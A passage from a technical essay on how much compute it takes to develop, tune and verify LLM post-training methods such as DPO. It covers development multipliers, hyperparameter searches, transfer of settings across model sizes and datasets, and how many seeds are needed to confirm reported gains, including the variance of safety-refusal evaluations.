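An adopter will have to repeat some kinds of development and can skip others. Morrison and colleagues divide the hours by stage but not by kind of development, so their data don't show, for instance, how much of the 82.2% went on crashes.

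Hugging Face reports crashes and debugging separately from planned experiments. SmolLM3's ablations took 115,200 GPU-hours. An unexpected problem at full scale, and the restart and debugging that followed, took another 46,080, or 29% of the development compute and 11% of the total. Hugging Face advises teams to budget for the main run, the ablations and "a buffer for surprises". The right size for that buffer depends on the adopting team's own cluster and software, so the paper that introduced a method won't help much in estimating it.

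The final-run figure can also include time lost to crashes. Ettinger and colleagues include all crash resumptions in their pretraining times. They also lost at least one day to instability out of roughly five days of reinforcement learning on the large model. Time lost to a crash probably counts towards the final run if the team resumes that run, but it counts as development if the team abandons the run and starts again with new settings.

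Some failed experiments are worth publishing because other teams may otherwise spend computing power repeating them. Ettinger and colleagues tried continuing SFT on the preferred answers from their DPO data, and the average score of their 7-billion-parameter development model fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to train the same model to prefer those answers over ones from a much weaker model, the score rose to 72.9. Anyone who reads this can skip the first experiment. They also report in a footnote that adding puzzles and rewards for controlling length didn't help.

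The team that develops a method does most of the computing for ablations. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred, many of them to choose between model architectures. A team that adopts the published design doesn't have to repeat them, although it may want to test one or two parts that seem likely to behave differently on its own data.

Development totals can also include work for other models. The experiments on the smaller Olmo model shaped the larger one, so the computing used for development can't be assigned to a single model. The team also released the RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Morrison and colleagues don't list these among the final runs, so if the total includes the RL-Zero hours, they count as development even though they produced released models.

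A single sweep can include both final runs and development runs. For the large model's SFT, the team trained with four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Two of these runs are listed among the final runs, at about 9,000 GPU-hours each, because the team merged the resulting models into one. The other two presumably count as development. If the team had kept only the best model, a third run would have counted as development, though the total compute would have been the same.

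### Publishing one multiplier per project

Morrison and colleagues propose that developers should at least report a multiplier for development alongside the cost of the final run. An adopter that saw "5.6" next to a final-run figure would know that the team had needed more than one attempt. A multiplier also reveals less than a total. A company could publish one without revealing its budget, at least if competitors can't estimate the cost of its final run.

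The multiple would first need a fixed definition. Morrison and colleagues suggest the wording "development cost was N× the final training cost", which makes N 4.6 for Olmo 3. Dividing total compute by final-run compute gives 5.6, and using total energy, including synthetic data, gives 6.3. All three are correct, so a reader who saw only the number wouldn't know which definition it used.

More seriously, a single multiplier for the whole project doesn't show how much the stages differ. Suppose an adopter wants to repeat only the DPO stage of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, where the final run took 775 GPU-hours, or $1,550 at $2 per hour. Applying the project's multiplier of 5.6 gives a budget of about $8,700, while applying the DPO multiplier of 35 gives about $54,000. The first figure is probably too low for a team that tunes thoroughly, but the second includes the cost of working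 out how to build the preference pairs, which the adopter can read about for free.

Counting tuning runs gives a figure in between. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports a search over 18 DPO configurations for a model with 4 billion parameters. At 775 GPU-hours each, 18 full runs would cost about $28,000. The number of runs an adopter needs depends on whether tuned settings carry over between models.

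A multiplier can also fall when a project uses more computing. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors. This lengthened the final run and so lowered the multiplier for that stage, although the team had not reduced the computing used for experiments. Comparing two projects by their multipliers could therefore make the one with the longer final run look more efficient.

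Most of these problems would go away if teams published GPU-hours for each stage, as Morrison and colleagues did and recommend. To distinguish the kinds of development, teams would also need to record the reason for each run. An engineer could do this in a few seconds by adding a label such as "tuning", "ablation" or "restart" when starting a job.

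## How much tuning does a method need, and must each adopter repeat it?

Tuning is the part of development an adopter is most likely to have to repeat. Development used 97.1% of the compute for Olmo 3's DPO stage, but an adopter can skip some of that work by reading what the team learned. The best learning rate is harder to reuse, because it may depend on the adopter's model and data. If it doesn't, an adopter can copy a few settings from an appendix and train once.

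### How a search works

Engineers choose a range for each hyperparameter, train one model at each of several settings, and score the models on validation data held out of training. They keep the setting with the highest score. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the compute those runs use.

A grid search trains a model for every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Three values for each of three hyperparameters means 27 runs, and a fourth hyperparameter would raise that to 81. Random search draws each setting at random from a chosen range. It usually does better than a grid of the same size, because a grid of 27 runs covers only three learning rates while 27 random draws cover 27. Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next setting. It can find good settings sooner, but *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) points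 out that it is harder to run in parallel and harder for others to reproduce. Adjusting settings by hand is the least reproducible approach, because two engineers will make different guesses.

### How extra tries create a gain

The best score in a search tends to rise with the number of tries, even if nothing about the method changes. Dodge and colleagues worked out by how much. Suppose engineers draw n settings at random, and V is the validation score of a single setting. The best of the n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

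$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\big]$$

Suppose a hypothetical method scores 60 with one in ten of its possible settings and 50 with the rest. The chance that n random draws of settings all miss the good ones is 0.9ⁿ, so the expected best score is 60 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 56.5 |
| 20 | 58.8 |

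If a researcher renamed this method, tried 20 settings, and compared the best result with one run of the original at a random setting, the renamed method would score 7.8 points higher on average, even though the two methods are identical. Real baselines usually do better than a random setting because someone has already tuned their defaults on another model. How much better depends on how well those settings work on the new model.

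A team can estimate the true probabilities from the scores its search has already produced, so plotting the expected best score against n takes no extra training. The estimated best score is slightly low because the estimator allows the same score to be drawn more than once. With 20 observed scores, for example, 20 draws would miss the best one 36% of the time. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticised the estimator, and its inventors later compared three alternatives in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. A bigger obstacle for alignment papers is that the formula assumes random draws, while most alignment teams search a grid.

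Which method scores higher can also depend on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two classifiers that judge the sentiment of sentences. With fewer than about ten tries, a simple logistic regression had the higher expected score, and with more tries a neural network did. Two older papers that disagreed over such classifiers could both be right if one team had tried five settings and the other thirty. Dodge and colleagues also used published scores to estimate how much search was needed to reach them. For one paper they estimated about 18 GPU-days of unreported search, and in another the baselines had too small a tuning budget. These classifiers predate the era of large language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any method with settings to choose.

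### What is left when the baseline is tuned too

Researchers who propose a variant of DPO often run a grid search for their own method, then compare its best configuration with a baseline at fixed default settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) identified this practice and compared methods after running a search for each one. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, the length-normalised version of DPO that the *Tülu 3* team used. SimPO drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a margin, γ.

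The three methods performed nearly equally at their best settings. DPO's answers averaged 1.6 on the reward model used for scoring, and the other two methods averaged within about 0.05 of that. SimPO won 51.1% of direct comparisons with DPO. This small lead may be partly due to SimPO's larger search, which covered 24 combinations of β and γ at each learning rate, compared with five values of β for DPO.

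The methods differed more when they were not at their best settings. At the 75th percentile of each method's settings, DPO's win rate against SimPO was 44.3%, down from 47.5% at the peak, and many DPO runs never improved on the starting model. The case for SimPO or LN-DPO is therefore stronger than the peak scores suggest for an adopter that can do only a few runs. The comparison took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, so the team limited it to a small set of models and datasets. The compute required is probably also why few others have run a similar comparison.

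Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, reached a similar result with different variants. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to prefer correct steps in school mathematics problems over steps with altered digits, and tuned each method separately. DPO solved 58.9% of the test problems. IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, solved 56.4%. ORPO, which merges preference training with SFT, solved 55.4%. KTO, which can learn from single answers marked good or bad, solved 54.6%, no better than the model before this training. None of the newer methods outperformed DPO, which they were meant to improve, though DPO's lead over IPO was only 33 questions out of 1,319, so their order could easily change in a repeat.

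In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Amazon Web Services write that earlier researchers may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported baselines that were too weak. They searched eight learning rates for every method, along with each method's own hyperparameters. They also added a new loss term to DPO, IPO and SimPO, which penalises the model if a preferred answer becomes much less likely than it was before training. They tested two base models on two benchmarks. Compared with the tuned baselines, five of the twelve scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same, even though the new term had its own hyperparameter, with five values to try. The team acknowledges that the term adds little to the scores, but argues that it reaches them with less disturbance to the original model.

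One gain in the same paper did hold up. Chen, Liu and colleagues also changed the preference data, using a large language model to pick the best of five answers through head-to-head comparisons. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this raised DPO's win rate on one benchmark from 58% to 73% and SimPO's from 65% to 85%. But which method did better varied with the preference data and the model being trained. SimPO beat DPO by 12 points with this data but lost by 6 when a smaller model picked the answers. On a Mistral model, DPO won by 7 points with the large model's picks.

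Pre-DPO, which changes the training procedure, still outperformed tuned baselines. Pan and colleagues found average improvements of about 2.5 points on two benchmarks, but the method required a second round of tuning.

### Seventeen algorithms with the same budget

In the largest search, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 RLHF algorithms the same compute budget on a Google model with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and one setting specific to the algorithm, chosen after talking to its inventors. Two of the three tasks involved summarising the same posts with different reward signals, and the third was based on Anthropic's conversations. DPO and IPO were among the best, as were some simple reinforcement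 learning methods that predate language models.

The project took over 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours (a TPU is Google's AI chip), or about nine TPU-hours per run. A single pass through the grid would take 1,377 runs. Some of the winning learning rates aren't among the three values listed, so the team must have searched more widely than it described. It withheld the hardware details "for privacy reasons", so an adopter can't convert the hours into money.

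Spangher and colleagues published the best settings so that readers could skip the search, but those settings often changed with the task. Only three of the fifteen algorithms with published settings had the same best settings on all three tasks. DPO's best learning rate stayed the same, but its best penalty weight was 0.05 on one task and 0.3 on the others. IPO's best learning rate varied tenfold. These changes don't necessarily matter, since several settings may be almost equally good, in which case chance determines which one scores highest. One has to measure how much worse a copied setting does on the new task to know whether an adopter loses anything by using it.

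### What DPO tuning costs and what it is worth

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues made that measurement for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). They used five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each size with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 release. They tried the same nine settings on every size, combining three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 millionths) with three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They then added settings where a size seemed to need them, for a total of 70 runs. Another 72 runs covered three Llama models and a second preference dataset.

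| Model | Settings | Training (GPU-hours) | Evaluation (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 410 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 356 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 723 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 500 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 614 |
| Llama, three sizes | 27 | 1,224 | 338 |
| Qwen3, second dataset | 45 | 507 | 454 |
| Total | 142 | 8,454 | 3,395 |

The total of 11,849 H100 GPU-hours would cost about $24,000 at $2 an hour. Scoring the models, which is easy to forget when budgeting for a search, took 29% of the hours. Most adopters would need a smaller share, because the team also scored unfinished models and used two judges. The total excludes crashed and cancelled jobs and the SFT runs, and appears to exclude a preliminary search of 100 trials.

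The choice of settings mattered more than the decision to use DPO. Mahadik and colleagues rated the models in Elo points, a scale from chess that converts win rates into ratings. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, which means the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's own improvement over the starting model was 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. An adopter that used the worst settings would have paid for a training run that left the model rated below its starting point.

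The team trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of the 295-point gap between the best and worst of the 18 runs is luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

Rafailov and colleagues' report of good results with "virtually no tuning" looks optimistic next to this. Their default β of 0.1 is higher than any value in Mahadik and colleagues' main grids, where the lowest value, 0.01, gave the best overall score at every size. Since nobody tested the default in those grids, it may still work tolerably on these models. But an adopter who searched only near the published value could easily have missed the better settings.

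### Do tuned settings carry over?

Many teams would like to tune on a small model and reuse the result on a large one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by taking the best of the nine shared settings on one model size and using it on another. They scored the result by its regret, which runs from 0 (as good as the best of the nine on the new model) to 1 (as bad as the worst). The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

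| Tuned on | Used on | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 0.00 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 0.29 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 1.00 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.22 |
| 8B | 4B | 0.03 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.78 |
| 14B | 4B | 0.25 |

The setting that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the next size up, while reusing the 0.6-billion model's best setting on the 8-billion model did far less harm. Closeness in size therefore doesn't predict how well a setting will transfer. Larger models tended to do best with lower learning rates, but the best rate rose between the two smallest sizes, and five models are too few to establish a rule. The smallest model is also less reliable as a stand-in for larger ones, because its answers were so hard to tell apart that the two judge models disagreed about which settings were better.

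Settings didn't reliably carry over between model families either. In comparisons of Qwen3 and Llama models of about the same size, the nine settings ranked in a similar order for the smallest pair but in roughly opposite orders for the two larger pairs.

Changing the preference data could be just as damaging. The team repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, starting from the same SFT models. At 0.6 billion parameters, the best setting was unchanged. At 8 and 14 billion, the best setting for the Olmo data was the worst for UltraFeedback, and vice versa. This may be because UltraFeedback has fewer pairs, so a single pass makes 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a model with fewer updates may need larger ones. If so, a learning rate chosen on a large dataset may be especially unreliable for an adopter with a small one.

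Regret doesn't show how many points separate 0 from 1, so a regret of 1 matters little where all nine settings are about equally good. With one seed per setting, some of the disagreement between sizes will also be noise. But the reversals at 8 and 14 billion parameters appear in both directions, and the spread at 4 billion shows that the choice of setting can matter a lot. For a new model or dataset, an adopter should treat a published setting as the starting point for a small search, as Mahadik and colleagues recommend.

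The best setting also depends on what the adopter is tuning for. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for conversation and five times that for tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics and science questions. A published setting reflects the original team's choice of benchmarks, so an adopter with other priorities might want a different one even on the same model and data.

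### Cheaper ways to choose a setting

Validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training, hardly predicted how good the models were, though it would be the easiest way to compare settings because it needs no generated answers or judge. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across the five sizes, and 0.62 on the conversation benchmarks alone. At the smallest size, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for conversation. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable, but the loss was also inconsistent when the team compared only learning rates at a fixed β. An adopter therefore has to budget for generating and scoring answers.

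Stopping runs early worked much better. After 600 steps, about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings resembled the final one. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 for the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting at step 600 was also the best at the end.

A search could therefore train every setting for 30% of a run and finish only the most promising. At 4 billion parameters, a full run took about 99 GPU-hours. Taking 18 settings to the 30% mark and completing the best three would use about 745 GPU-hours, compared with 1,787 for 18 full runs. That is still 7.5 times as much compute as the final run, before evaluation. Keeping several candidates is safer than keeping one because early rankings can mislead. On UltraFeedback at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation between the early and final rankings for conversation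 was only 0.08 after 20% of training, then recovered to 0.72 by 30%.

The team simulated four adaptive search methods by interpolating between its recorded runs. With enough compute for about sixteen full runs, the most consistent method beat random search by a small margin. With enough for two, none did, because the compute ran out before the methods had useful results to adapt to. An adopter with enough compute for only a handful of runs may as well choose settings at random.

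### Methods designed to need less tuning

Some researchers try to remove the hyperparameters instead. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, began with SimPO, whose β and γ engineers have to tune together. They found that when the two answers in each preference pair were close in quality, the trained model won 3% of comparisons with γ at 6 and 49% with γ at 1. When the answers clearly differed in quality, the same change had almost no effect. The right γ depends on the data, and an engineer can't tell what it is by looking at the pairs.

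Fan and colleagues' method takes the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities and divides it by the absolute value of their sum. The hyperparameter β appears in both parts of the fraction, so it cancels, and the result always lies between −1 and 1. That leaves one hyperparameter, ξ, the gap that training aims for. The engineer runs the starting model over the preference data once, without training, and sets ξ near the top of the range of gaps. This replaces a grid of training runs. Fan and colleagues suggest the 90th to 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for data with large gaps. They report that results change little within a sensible range, but the evidence so far comes from the method's inventors.

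According to Fan and colleagues, earlier attempts to reduce tuning had drawbacks. β-DPO adjusts β during training, but someone still has to tune its starting value. AlphaDPO adjusts SimPO's margin, but adds a new hyperparameter and brings back the reference model that SimPO had removed. SimPER has no hyperparameters in its loss, but performs less well.

LN-DPO is a more modest improvement. It still needs a β, but in Ahrabian and colleagues' search, a larger share of its settings gave good results than of plain DPO's, so an adopter who can try only a few settings is less likely to end up with a bad one.

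All of these methods still need a learning rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues found preference methods "extremely sensitive" to it, and the best value varied with both model size and dataset in the Qwen3 experiments. Removing β and γ can cut a grid of 48 runs to eight, but each adopter still has to do those eight runs on its own model.

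## How many repeated runs does a reported gain need?

A search picks the setting that scored highest, and part of any score is luck. A published gain of a point or two may come from one lucky random seed, and a team that copies every setting could still fail to reproduce it. Repeated runs would reveal this, but each one takes as much compute as the original. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites an audit of 85 NLP papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

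### Three sources of spread

A method's score can change because someone retrains the model, because the model generates different answers, or because the test contains different questions.

The seed controls random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. Each model always output its most likely next word during the test, so the 7.7-point range came from training.

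In normal use, a language model draws each word at random, favouring likelier words. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest word. Above zero, an unchanged model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three rounds of answers from fixed models on 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 0.7 to 1.2 points.

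The test questions are also a sample, so another thousand questions of the same kind would give a different score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this uncertainty at ±3.4 points for their benchmark, and estimate that the spread from retraining was about twice as large.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to separate the effects of the questions and the sampled answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

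A is the score on one answer, x is the question and ε is the random draw that produced the answer. The first term on the right measures how much the average score differs between questions, and the second measures how much the score varies when the model answers the same question again. A team can estimate both from a single trained model, so neither term measures how much the score would vary if the team trained the model again.

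### Why error bars leave out retraining

The scores from one test are enough to estimate the error from a finite test set. Estimating the variation from sampling requires sampling again, which takes a little computing, and estimating the variation from training requires a whole new training run.

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SHARD* with a method for making models more helpful on sensitive questions. The model rewrites a worrying request into a safer one, uses it to improve its own answer, and then trains on the improved answers. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training took 19.4 GPU-hours, and generating and judging the test answers took about one. Repeating both the training and the test therefore takes about twenty times as much GPU time as repeating the test alone.

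Manoranjan and colleagues tested seven models but lacked the resources to retrain them all with several seeds. Instead, they generated answers to 50 prompts five times with each of two trained models. Win rates ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% for one model and from 66.0% to 75.5% for the other. The researchers state that repeating the answers doesn't replace retraining. They also ran significance tests across prompts, and nearly all the results were highly significant. But those tests treat the trained model as fixed, so they can't show whether a second training run would do as well.

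The team could probably have retrained one small model. They write that smaller models need proportionally less computing, so one training run for their 8-billion-parameter model would take a little over 2 GPU-hours. Training it with four more seeds would have taken about 9 GPU-hours, less than half of what one run on the largest model took.

Where even that takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score moves between the last few saved copies of the model in a single run. This takes much less compute, but it could miss a run that went wrong early and then settled at a low score.

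### Twenty versions of DPO, five seeds each

Li (2026) did repeat training runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using plain DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds for each method, and tested the 100 resulting models on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average score (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
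|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. But with 19 comparisons, about one would pass that threshold by luck. Li therefore divided 0.05 by 19, a standard correction that lowers the threshold to 0.0026. After the correction, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

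Li concludes that adopters can safely use plain DPO, but two features of the study limit that advice. The configuration lists the same learning rate, one millionth, for every method it covers, and some variants may have done badly because that rate didn't suit them. Training also visibly went wrong for three variants, and the loss for one of them rose to 84.

The ranking also reversed on a larger model. With 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning beat DPO, and SimPO came last. With 7 billion, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA and full training differed little in a check at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the reversal to size. But Li did not measure seed variance at 7 billion parameters, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily be luck, though its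 nine-point lead over supervised fine-tuning probably isn't.

### Different seeds, identical runs

Li trained some of the 7-billion-parameter models with two seeds, but a software fault made the runs identical. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order in which a model sees its training examples. It has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code didn't change it, so every run used the same order. Each run also started from the same pretrained model, so almost nothing could vary between runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

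After fixing the fault, Li trained DPO three more times at that size and got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original score. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Before the fix, the spread was zero, which a reader might have taken for unusual reliability. Li suspects that the same fault affects other studies. Scores that match to the last digit across seeds are a warning sign that an adopter can easily check for.

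The fault also casts some doubt on the 100-run comparison. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, yet the test scores of all 20 varied. Li doesn't explain how scores could differ after identical training when the model always chose the most likely next word. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in that comparison but 0.61 in the three runs after the fix, and the estimated number of runs a comparison needs depends heavily on which figure is used.

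### The number of runs

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation σ across seeds, and a team trains each one n times. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gain δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

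$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ at 2.27 points, a 1-point gain needs about 81 runs per method, and a 4-point gain needs about 5. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The table applies the formula to four published values of σ. The value of 1.0 is the top of the range that *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports for reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model.

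| Source of σ | σ (points) | Runs for a 1-point gain | Runs for a 2-point gain | Runs for a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, DPO after the fix | 0.61 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B | 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Li, DPO in the 100-run comparison | 2.27 | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 | 304 | 76 | 19 |

The smallest entries are too low in practice, because the formula assumes that the team already knows σ, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. For Li's five DPO runs, it is about 1.4 to 6.5 points, so a 1-point gain might need anywhere from 30 runs to more than 600.

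An adopter can't assume a typical value either. *Correctness vs Efficiency* found a standard deviation below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports 0.3 points across three training runs, no more than the spread from resampling answers. Training variance isn't always larger than sampling variance, but a team has to retrain at least once or twice to find out.

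With a standard deviation of 2.27, the formula gives five seeds an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 4 points, or 5.5 under the corrected threshold, rather than the 1-point gain Li states. ORPO's 4-point lead could therefore be real even though it failed the test. Li's results give no good reason to expect an improvement from most of the variants, but they don't show that the variants are equally good.

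Kirouane and Petrocheilos did a similar calculation and found that a 90% chance of detection required about 11 runs per configuration for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, both more than they had the resources to run. The repeats they did run led them to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. One effect of 6.9 points survived because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models rather than from a single pair. A team that has already run many ablations can sometimes do the same by treating runs that share one choice but differ in others as repeats for that choice.

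### What the runs would cost

Comparing two methods with 81 runs each takes 162 training runs. The table applies this count to DPO on models of different sizes. It uses training times from Li and from the *Tülu 3* team and assumes, for illustration, that σ is 2.27 points throughout.

| Model | GPU-hours per run | 4-point gain (10 runs) | 1-point gain (162 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (Li) | 0.33 | 3 | 54 |
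| 7B with LoRA (Li) | 6 | 60 | 972 |
| 8B (*Tülu 3*) | 80 | 800 | 12,960 |
| 70B (*Tülu 3*) | 1,216 | 12,160 | 196,992 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, confirming a 1-point gain would cost about $110 on the smallest model and $394,000 on the largest, excluding evaluation. Confirming a 4-point gain on the largest model would cost about $24,000. An adopter would be very unlikely to pay $394,000 to confirm a 1-point gain, and the method's inventor probably wouldn't either.

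Testing on a small model is affordable, but Li's reversed ranking shows that the winner there may lose on a larger one. Most adopters therefore can neither rely on a gain of about a point from a single run on a large model nor afford to check it. If a paper published its standard deviation, they could at least work out which gains are worth testing.

### Single runs in safety tests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers, using five seeds for each dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

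They generated those answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the range includes chance variation in sampling as well as in training. Even so, a researcher who trained one model with a safety fix and one without could see a nine-point improvement from a fix that did nothing. The main effect was much larger than this spread. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so a single run would have revealed the problem, but it would not have been enough to compare fixes.

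Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked at sampling alone, giving 876 harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, at four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a single answer disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of the requests. The figure was 1.3% with the temperature fixed at zero and 9.7% with it fixed at one. Across all temperatures, taking the majority of three answers reduced the disagreement to about 5%, and taking the majority of ten reduced it to about 2%.

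These errors partly cancel out in an overall refusal rate, since some make the model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous. They matter more to an adopter whose model must refuse specific requests. The majority can also be the wrong standard for safety, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Among requests that a model fully answered at least once, the median expected number of attempts before it did so was two.

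The AI judge adds some noise too. When one of the Qwen models gave the same answer five times, word for word, the judge still labeled it inconsistently for 9 of 154 requests.

Retraining can change individual answers without changing the overall score much. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, five times to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but pairs of the models disagreed on an average of about 21% of the examples. Something similar could happen with refusals, though this wasn't a safety task. An adopter that retrains its model should repeat its tests of specific requests, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

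### More seeds or more settings?

A team with a limited budget has to choose between repeating a setting and trying a new one. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, have the most data on this choice, though from robot control and Atari games rather than language models. They used nearly a million GPU-hours to train models with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying up to 200 settings for most combinations.

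Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83% with outliers removed. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. This suggests searching first and repeating only the best settings. Repeating a badly tuned baseline ten times gives a precise estimate of its performance but doesn't show how well it would do if tuned properly. Differences between the good settings a search finds may be mostly luck, so an adopter needn't put much effort into identifying the best one.

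The search can also replace some repeated runs. Omi and colleagues ranked algorithms by the average score of each algorithm's best quarter of settings, and the ranking closely matched one from separate runs with five seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on one measure and 0.83 on another. If this holds for DPO, an adopter that has tried 18 settings already has four or five good runs from which to judge the spread.

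### When one run is enough

One run per method can be enough when the gain is much larger than the spread between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two ways of training AI agents to do machine learning work, with three seeds for each. On tasks like those in training, the new method's success rate was 20.8 points higher and the older method's standard deviation was 1 point, so any single pair of runs would have shown which was better. On less familiar tasks the lead was only 5 points, and a single pair would have been less convincing. The team had to repeat runs to learn the spread, but others with a similar set-up can use its figure as a rough guide.

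The number of runs needed also depends on what is being measured. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for measurements such as speed, where repeated timings on one model show the uncertainty, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy. In the Greek experiment, all three runs reasoned in Greek almost without exception, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. One run would have been enough to show that the model had learned to reason in Greek, but not how reliably it followed the answer format.

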